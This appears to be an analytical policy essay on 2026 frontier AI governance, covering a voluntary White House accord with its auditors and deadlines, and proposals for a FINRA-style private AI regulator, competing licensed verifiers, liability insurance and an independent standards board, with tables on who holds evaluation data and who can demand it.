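Six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four parts as safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The companies promised to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to prevent hacking.

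The September text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on December 3, and the White House published them on social media that evening. By December 31, each company is due to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan points out.

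*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but the White House announced no way to enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended the accord as a start. That is fair for a three-month-old agreement, particularly while Congress is doing nothing, but the accord will be hard to judge without seeing what the auditors find.

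The board committees are supposed to review internal progress reports on the companies' controls. Duball's account of the accord mentions no official, legislator, other developer or any other outsider who will receive the auditors' findings. Directors can ask difficult questions and may be able to replace a chief executive, so a board committee is a real forum for accountability, but it represents the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, and directors who tried to delay an important model over his objections might lose their seats.

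Some of the signatories have supported stricter terms. In June, Anthropic proposed that the law require outside evaluators to review a developer's risk report and publish their opinion, including whether the developer's redactions were justified. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that the government should be able to block the release of models that fail safety tests. The accord does not prevent Anthropic from letting its own auditor publish.

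The new deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments, which had no system for monitoring whether companies carried them out. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies publish a report on what they had done about each commitment six months after making it. Outsiders will at least be able to ask on January 1 whether each company has an auditor and who it is.

### How the government handles its own findings

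The federal government is not obviously more open than these private bodies. The White House declined to publish its framework for vetting new models, so outsiders don't know what would make it object to one, and smaller developers can't prepare for tests they haven't seen. Officials may have good reason to keep individual test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to answer them, but that reason doesn't apply to the criteria or the appeals process.

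Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the deadlines with the companies. He once chaired the SEC, so he has some experience overseeing a private regulator, FINRA. People who worry that officials will use dangerous capabilities for their own operations may be uneasy about an intelligence chief leading the task force. A congressional committee can summon him, whereas voters have no such power over a company's auditor.

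The answers to the five questions from the discussion of legitimacy are similar across the private arrangements. California has the most complete rules, but most have not yet taken effect.

| | Frontier Model Forum | California's auditors and IVOs | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it? | The companies that support it | The developer hires it, and the state registers or designates it | The developer |
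| Who can inspect its files uninvited? | No regulator | The state, after a misconduct report | Nobody announced so far |
| Who can appeal? | No public procedure | An auditor facing removal, but not the public | No public procedure |
| What must it publish? | Nothing about its findings | Its methods, but not its findings | Nothing announced so far |
| What happens if it fails? | Members can stop sharing | It can lose its status, and the attorney general may act | The developer can replace it |

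### How much power these bodies have so far

None of these bodies can stop a model's release, and under the rules described here, no official decision depends on what they report. In most of these cases the developer decides and knows more than the custodian, so the custodian gains little real authority. The relocation argument therefore describes a future risk better than the present situation. The federal government, by contrast, showed in June that it can take models off the market.

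The private bodies have some influence. A warning shared through the Forum can lead five other companies to change their safeguards, and the Forum's guidance on dangerous requests could affect what hundreds of millions of people can ask a chatbot. Users have no say in that guidance, and the Forum keeps the most sensitive material private. An unfavorable audit might persuade a board to delay a model. These effects could be entirely beneficial, but there would be little public evidence of them.

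IVOs could also gain power without anyone voting for it, if courts and insurers came to rely on their opinions or short-staffed officials accepted those opinions without reading the evidence. Illinois officials are better placed than California's to notice lenient auditors, because they can compare one report with another.

Outsiders still cannot see the most important facts: whether a Forum member has ever withheld a serious finding from the others, whether the government hears about dangers as soon as competitors do, and whether any developer has delayed a release because of an outside evaluator. The names of the accord's auditors may be public by January, but knowing them would not answer any of these questions. California's verifiers need not send their first annual reports until at least a year after the state designates them. If the agency uses all the time it has, the legislature will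 receive the first reports in 2029, and they need not include any findings.

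## Proposals for a private AI regulator under government supervision, and the objections

No private body can yet stop the release of an AI model, but during 2026 several people proposed one that could, most of them basing it on FINRA. The proposals and the replies to them show what informed people expect to go wrong, but not how such a body would behave, since none exists.

### From an essay to a stalled executive order

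In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (April 2026), Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, proposed that Congress turn the Frontier Model Forum into a regulator, require every leading developer to join, and create a new agency to supervise it. He thinks competition is the main obstacle to safety. A company that tests for longer releases its models later and loses customers, so each company cuts corners because it expects the others to. Anthropic gave roughly this reason for abandoning one of its safety guarantees.

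His example resembles the biological-weapon finding that a hypothetical Californian developer kept to itself. A model scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer must then run further tests and send the results to the Forum, which can block the release if the results are bad. If the developer releases the model without completing these steps, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the Forum does nothing, the agency can sue to suspend the model.

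In June, Google published a plan for a FINRA-style body it called a "FARO", according to Thomas. On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. The body could also slow the industry down if necessary, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. Developers would at first volunteer their models for testing at least 30 days before release, and testing could become compulsory once the evaluations had proved effective. Kahn lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among the supporters. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who usually opposes regulating technology, preferred the idea to direct government regulation of developers.

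Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Bloomberg, whose report was reprinted as Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), could not establish how the regulator would assess models, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organization, but by August it had stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. A Chinese summary of that outlet's later reporting, 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves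 before it went further.

OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify auditors, but nobody has said how enforcement would work, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The companies had first wanted a federally supervised body, and most of the arguments for a FINRA for AI depend on that supervision.

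### How Thomas's design answers the relocation argument

On July 30 Thomas published a much more detailed plan, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. The relocation argument assumes that no elected body can penalize a custodian or make it explain itself, and most of the plan is meant to ensure that one can.

Thomas proposes a board on which independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three, as they do at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The developers could not then pass anything without some independent support. In November, however, FINRA asked the SEC to allow an industry majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). In April Thomas had proposed a seat for every member company, but by July he wanted the developers to elect their governors jointly, which would make it harder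 for one company to push through a rule that mostly hurts its competitors.

A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each independent governor, who would then need the votes of most industry governors and most of the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects but does not control. The arrangement also gives developers a veto. On a board like FINRA's, five of the ten industry governors could block any candidate. If they did so each time an independent governor's term ended, the independents would lose their majority after two vacancies, and the industry would gain one after a third. Thomas doesn't say what happens to an empty seat. Congress could prevent the problem by letting governors stay until their successors take office.

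A supervising agency in the Commerce Department would oversee the board and be built around the model-testing staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The supervisor could veto a candidate for the board, reject a rule or a budget, and examine and punish the regulator. It could also request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects the industry to write serious rules mainly because it would rather not have the government write them. He would confine the supervisor's changes to listed subjects, require it to give reasons and let the courts review disputes, to stop a hostile administration from taking over.

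A developer could appeal a penalty to the regulator's board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. These appeals protect companies but don't help the public if the regulator ignores a danger, so Thomas would also give the regulator a legal duty to enforce its rules. The supervisor could punish it for neglect or proceed against the developer directly. This would fill the gap in the horse-racing law, under which nobody reviews a decision not to investigate, but only if the supervisor found out about the violation.

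Developers' own staff might alert the regulator to problems. Each company would appoint safety officers, who would form a committee that could contact the regulator's board directly. Staff who approve evaluations might also need a license from the regulator, which they could lose for approving a misleading evaluation. In the biological-weapon example, managers who did nothing would have to deal with a colleague whose career depended partly on the regulator.

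A charge on companies that sell computing power would fund the regulator, and those companies would pass the cost on to everyone who uses AI. The law would set a minimum and a maximum charge so that neither the industry nor the supervisor could underfund the regulator. Some of the largest sellers, including Google, also develop leading models, but they could not threaten to withhold a payment the law requires. This makes the charge a better arrangement than FINRA's fees and fines.

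All these powers depend on information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a veto is worth little to a supervisor that doesn't know the facts. Thomas's supervisor would keep testing frontier models itself before release, which probably limits the regulator's influence more than the veto does. But he estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year and thinks Congress will not pay civil servants that much, which is one of his main reasons for wanting a private body. If he is right, the supervisor will often understand a model less well than the regulator does. Its power to examine the regulator should let it ask for test results, but Thomas doesn't say whether it would receive them automatically, or whether Congress or the public could demand them.

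### Protection from the president and from voters

Thomas also relies on the board to keep AI oversight out of the president's control. The president could not dismiss its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Recent leadership changes at CAISI show why someone might want this protection. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn.

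An obvious objection is that shielding the board from the president also shields it from voters. Someone who thinks the regulator is too lenient has no governor to vote against. A new president could have the supervisor block candidates for the board but could not choose them. Thomas can reply that the supervisor approves every rule and answers to an elected president, so voters keep an indirect say. That is true, but voters have this say only through the president, so the more influence it gives them, the less the board is shielded from the president.

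Congress offers a way around this dilemma, because its members answer to voters and the president can't dismiss them. The law could require the regulator to report serious findings to a few members of both parties who are cleared to read them. Thomas's plan has no such provision. He does suggest that political representatives might help choose the first independent governors, but after that the board and the supervisor would operate without Congress.

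### Secrets that matter to national security

In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* listed five problems that the FINRA proposals had not solved. The most original is espionage, and one of the paper's writers, Vinh Nguyen, used to be the chief AI officer at the National Security Agency. No FINRA examination has ever produced a national security secret, but a body with early access to every leading developer's models would soon hold many, making it one of the best targets for foreign spies. It might become another intelligence agency, without the usual protections, if it worked too closely with the existing ones, but if it kept too far from them, dangerous capabilities might go unexamined until an adversary discovered them.

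This is a serious difficulty for Thomas's claim about the president. The executive branch decides what is classified and who gets a security clearance, so a president who could not dismiss a governor might still be able to prevent that governor from reading the most important findings. Governors who vote without seeing the evidence provide little check on anyone.

Nguyen and his colleagues also doubt that a majority of public members keeps a board independent, because those members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They point out that evaluators today see only what each developer chooses to show them, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring how dangerous a model is. Compulsory membership would largely solve the access problem, but no arrangement of boards and vetoes will supply a method for measuring danger. A regulator could at least publish how uncertain its results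 are.

Their remedy is to separate three jobs that the FINRA proposals tend to combine: defining what counts as safe, building the shared tools for testing, and evaluating the models. AI companies could pay for the tools but not for the definitions. Thomas would separate the people who design tests from those who enforce the rules, but keep both in one organization. The Council's version should make the definitions more trustworthy and leave fewer people with a reason to see secret results, though whoever evaluates the models still becomes a custodian.

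### When supervision defeats its purpose

The Cato Institute argues that a FINRA for AI would be either dangerous or slow. A lightly supervised private body could decide which companies may compete without answering to anyone, while a heavily supervised one would acquire the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Cato cites as evidence the SEC's growing control over the securities industry's self-regulators.

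In an April essay, Thomas proposed that minor changes, such as an updated test of biological risk, could take effect immediately and that the supervising agency could suspend them later. In a July essay, he required the agency to approve every new rule, citing the private nondelegation doctrine, and did not mention the faster route. Requiring approval reduces the private regulator's speed advantage but does not necessarily eliminate it, because waiting a few weeks for approval may still be quicker than having an agency write the rule from scratch.

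Cato would divide the work among several private bodies, each supervised by an agency with existing expertise in its field. A body for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards for testing them. A federal agency would make any decision to compel disclosure or stop a release, or would promptly review it before it took effect.

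This arrangement has advantages as an answer to the relocation argument, because no private body would know everything and the government would keep the power to demand the facts. But spies would have several targets, some perhaps less well defended. Developers would look for the most lenient body, as Cato concedes. And a model that can both break into a laboratory's computers and explain what to do with the stolen files might not seem dangerous enough to either body alone.

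### Voluntary rules and a false sense of security

Hassabis proposes that testing start as voluntary and become compulsory after the evaluations have proved effective. Kahn quotes a response from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs a non-profit safety laboratory. Bengio accepts that a voluntary start may be practical, but he wants a clear and precise plan for making the rules mandatory and independent auditors to check that companies meet the standards. If the developers must agree that the evaluations are effective, they can keep testing voluntary for as long as it suits them. Meanwhile, they could submit their ordinary models and withhold the one that worries their own staff.

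Thomas would make membership compulsory by law. Until Congress acts, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilizing industry, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and exempt it from antitrust law. The government could then buy AI only from companies that follow the agreed standards. This would pressure developers that want federal contracts but would have very little effect on others.

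Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, raised a wider issue in a September essay, *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. The collapse of mortgage ratings in 2008 is a good reason to take his warning seriously, because regulators had relied on private ratings instead of their own judgment. Thomas's plan would not formally replace broader regulation, since his regulator would handle only catastrophic risks and other laws would cover matters such as copyright and lost jobs.

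The more likely danger is that legislators would feel they had dealt with AI and stop paying attention. An essay in The Dispatch makes this argument about private governance generally. Governments that leave the details to private bodies have less reason to understand the technology or stay in touch with experts, so they become less able to step in later. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts the same loss of effort. A supervisor with its own testing staff is the best protection in any of these plans, but those staff would need funding that continues through several years without a major incident.

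### Rules that hurt rivals

Large developers might write rules that they can meet and their competitors can't. 李 reports this fear about the planned Standards Authority, particularly among people who think open-source developers will have trouble taking part. Meta and many of the developers that publish their models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, but standards written by others could apply to them later.

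In his April essay, Thomas replied that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of following safety rules would hardly keep anyone out. His reply holds for rules that only cost money, but not for a rule requiring every developer to be able to withdraw a model after releasing it. A company that sells access through its own servers could comply quickly, while a company that lets people download its models could not comply no matter how much it spent. Such a rule might be justified, since a downloaded model cannot be recalled, but companies that sell access would also have a commercial reason to vote for it.

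By July, Thomas had taken some of these decisions away from the industry. The supervisor would set the model size at which a developer must join, initially at least 10^26 calculations in training, and would write the rules for models that anyone can download. Companies that deploy those models, and foreign developers, would have to obey without a vote. Giving these decisions to the supervisor removes the worst temptation, but those most likely to be harmed by a bad rule would still have to rely on public comments and the supervisor's goodwill.

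Thomas also sees a benefit in rivalry, because companies want the regulator to scrutinize their competitors and so somebody will always press for enforcement. But the board would hear appeals in contested cases, and almost half its members would come from the industry. The evidence might include test results from a competitor's unreleased model, and Thomas does not say whether governors with ties to a competitor would have to recuse themselves.

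### Licensed verifiers that compete

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets*, in which the government would license several private regulators and each developer would have to buy oversight from one of them. Legislators would set the goals, and the private regulators would write the technical rules. Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, of the advocacy group Fathom, explain this division in The Cognitive Revolution's *Private Governance*. For instance, a legislature might decide that a model must not give meaningful help with a biological weapon, and the regulators would compete to find the best test for this. But Hadfield and Freedman write in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that there are things only a government can do.

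Dean Ball proposes an optional version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers that join a certified private body would get protection from lawsuits over what their customers do with their models. According to Thomas, one member's safety failure could lead to the body losing its certification, and then every member would lose the protection. That gives companies a reason to join strict bodies and monitor one another. Thomas objects that the plan also allows bodies with few members, where companies would have few peers to pressure them.

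An optional system also depends on developers wanting what it offers. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Anton Leicht broadly supports the plan, but only for AI that companies develop in an ordinary market. A developer that kept its most capable model for its own researchers would have no customers, and so would not need protection from their misuse. Thomas's regulator, by contrast, would test models meant only for internal use.

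He also objects that under regulatory markets, the government can't tell whether the licensed regulators' results are right without running its own tests, so it pays for the same work twice. The point about cost is fair, but it also applies to his own proposal, since his supervisor would test models too. For anyone worried about the relocation argument, the duplication is worth paying for, because a government that relies entirely on its licensees can't notice when they all go easy on their clients.

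*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), identifies the main weakness of these proposals. Developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers, so a strict verifier could lose business to a lenient one. The false pollution reports in Gujarat and the rise in S&P's credit ratings after issuers began paying for them support this objection.

Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers may worry about being invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of outside evaluators, do not address this worry. A developer can make future access depend on a favorable result without saying so. Paying evaluators' fees from a common fund would not solve this problem, but a legal right of access, or a public body that assigns the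 evaluators, would remove most of it.

In July, members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House as a successor to the Obernolte and Trahan draft. The bill would also have verifiers report to federal overseers, so that the verifiers would not be the only people who know what they found. A verifier could still be lenient, but its lenient judgments would be in written reports that officials could read.

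### Insurance instead of verifiers

LawAI's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. A verifier keeps its fee even if it misses a danger. Insurers would have to pay the resulting claims, so they would have a financial reason to investigate a model properly and to charge more for a risky one.

This works only for losses the insurer would have to pay. Thomas notes that a pool of private insurers offers nuclear plants policies of $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner, and the government provides another layer above that. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and its developer has a $500 million policy. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $5 million. Halving that chance would be worth $500 million a year to the public but only $2.5 million to the insurer. A larger compulsory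 policy would narrow the gap if insurers were willing to sell one.

Insurers also need to know what they are insuring, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they can't see which models their customers use or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to check such claims. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that AI insurers will set prices in ways that make companies more careful. Another essay from LawAI disagrees, though it concedes that many things would have to go right.

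The developers could instead insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes that they set up a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and have members review each other's incidents. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a law that could push them to do this by making each company pay part of the cost of a competitor's catastrophe. The nuclear industry's mutual insurer is an encouraging precedent, although it worked alongside a strong public regulator. Thomas objects that shared liability would recreate a self-regulator through private bargaining, without public participation. He is right about information, because a mutual would collect every leading developer's incident reports on behalf of those same developers.

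An ordinary insurer would have little reason to warn the public either. It would naturally respond to an alarming finding by raising the premium or declining to renew the policy. State insurance commissioners can inspect its books, but they mainly check whether it can pay its claims. Like the central banks that oversaw SWIFT, they might come across the facts and consider them outside their responsibility.

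### A standard-setter outside government

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks that no federal AI regulator can be independent as long as the president can dismiss its leaders. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), he applies this criticism to the Treasury's plan, writing that by September its regulator was to report to a Treasury official. He argues that developers already have much of what they need, such as published safety frameworks and outside tests, but they lack a written standard for this work and independent auditors to verify that each company follows it.

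He takes the design from the International Accounting Standards Board, whose predecessor was run by the accounting profession for 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognize the predecessor's standards unless the organization changed. From 2001 the standard-setters worked full time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. The monitoring board that governments added in 2009 can veto candidates for the standards board but has no other power. For AI, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) had already proposed a permanent board, on the ground that inconsistent standards that nobody follows can be worse than none.

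The history supports Gadinis's claim that a private board can become independent, but it also shows that governments forced the change. The club reformed because it wanted something from the SEC. A board that writes AI standards would need similar leverage. For example, the government could buy only from companies with a clean audit, and the president controls most federal purchasing.

An advantage of separating the standard from the audit is that the people who write the standard don't need to see anyone's test results, so they gain little of the power that comes from secrets. The auditors gain it instead, and in accounting the audited company usually chooses and pays them. An audit of procedure can also miss a developer's failure to act on its results. In the biological-weapon example, an auditor might confirm that the developer ran the right tests, recorded the results and held the required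 meeting, even if the people at the meeting decided to do nothing.

### Who would hold the data and who could demand it

The designers have thought much harder about who should sit on the boards than about who may read the files.

| Proposal | Who would hold the data | Which outsiders could demand it | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas's supervised regulator | The regulator, and the supervisor for its own tests | The supervisor, by examining the regulator | Whether results reach the supervisor automatically, and whether Congress or the public could get them |
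| The Treasury's plan | The new regulator, presumably | Perhaps the SEC | What the regulator would assess and what the SEC would do |
| The Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The Authority, if it does its own testing | No government body | Its members, its role in testing and its powers |
| Cato Institute's specialized bodies | Each body, for its own field | Federal agencies | Who would see a finding that spans two fields |
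| Competing licensed verifiers | The verifier that the developer hires | The licensing government, as far as the law provides | How much of a finding officials would see, which already differs between California and Illinois |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | State insurance commissioners, mainly to check its finances | Whether the insurer would have to warn anyone |
| Gadinis's standard-setter | The developer and its auditor | Not the regulators, if they can only veto board members as in accounting | What the standard would make auditors report, and to whom |
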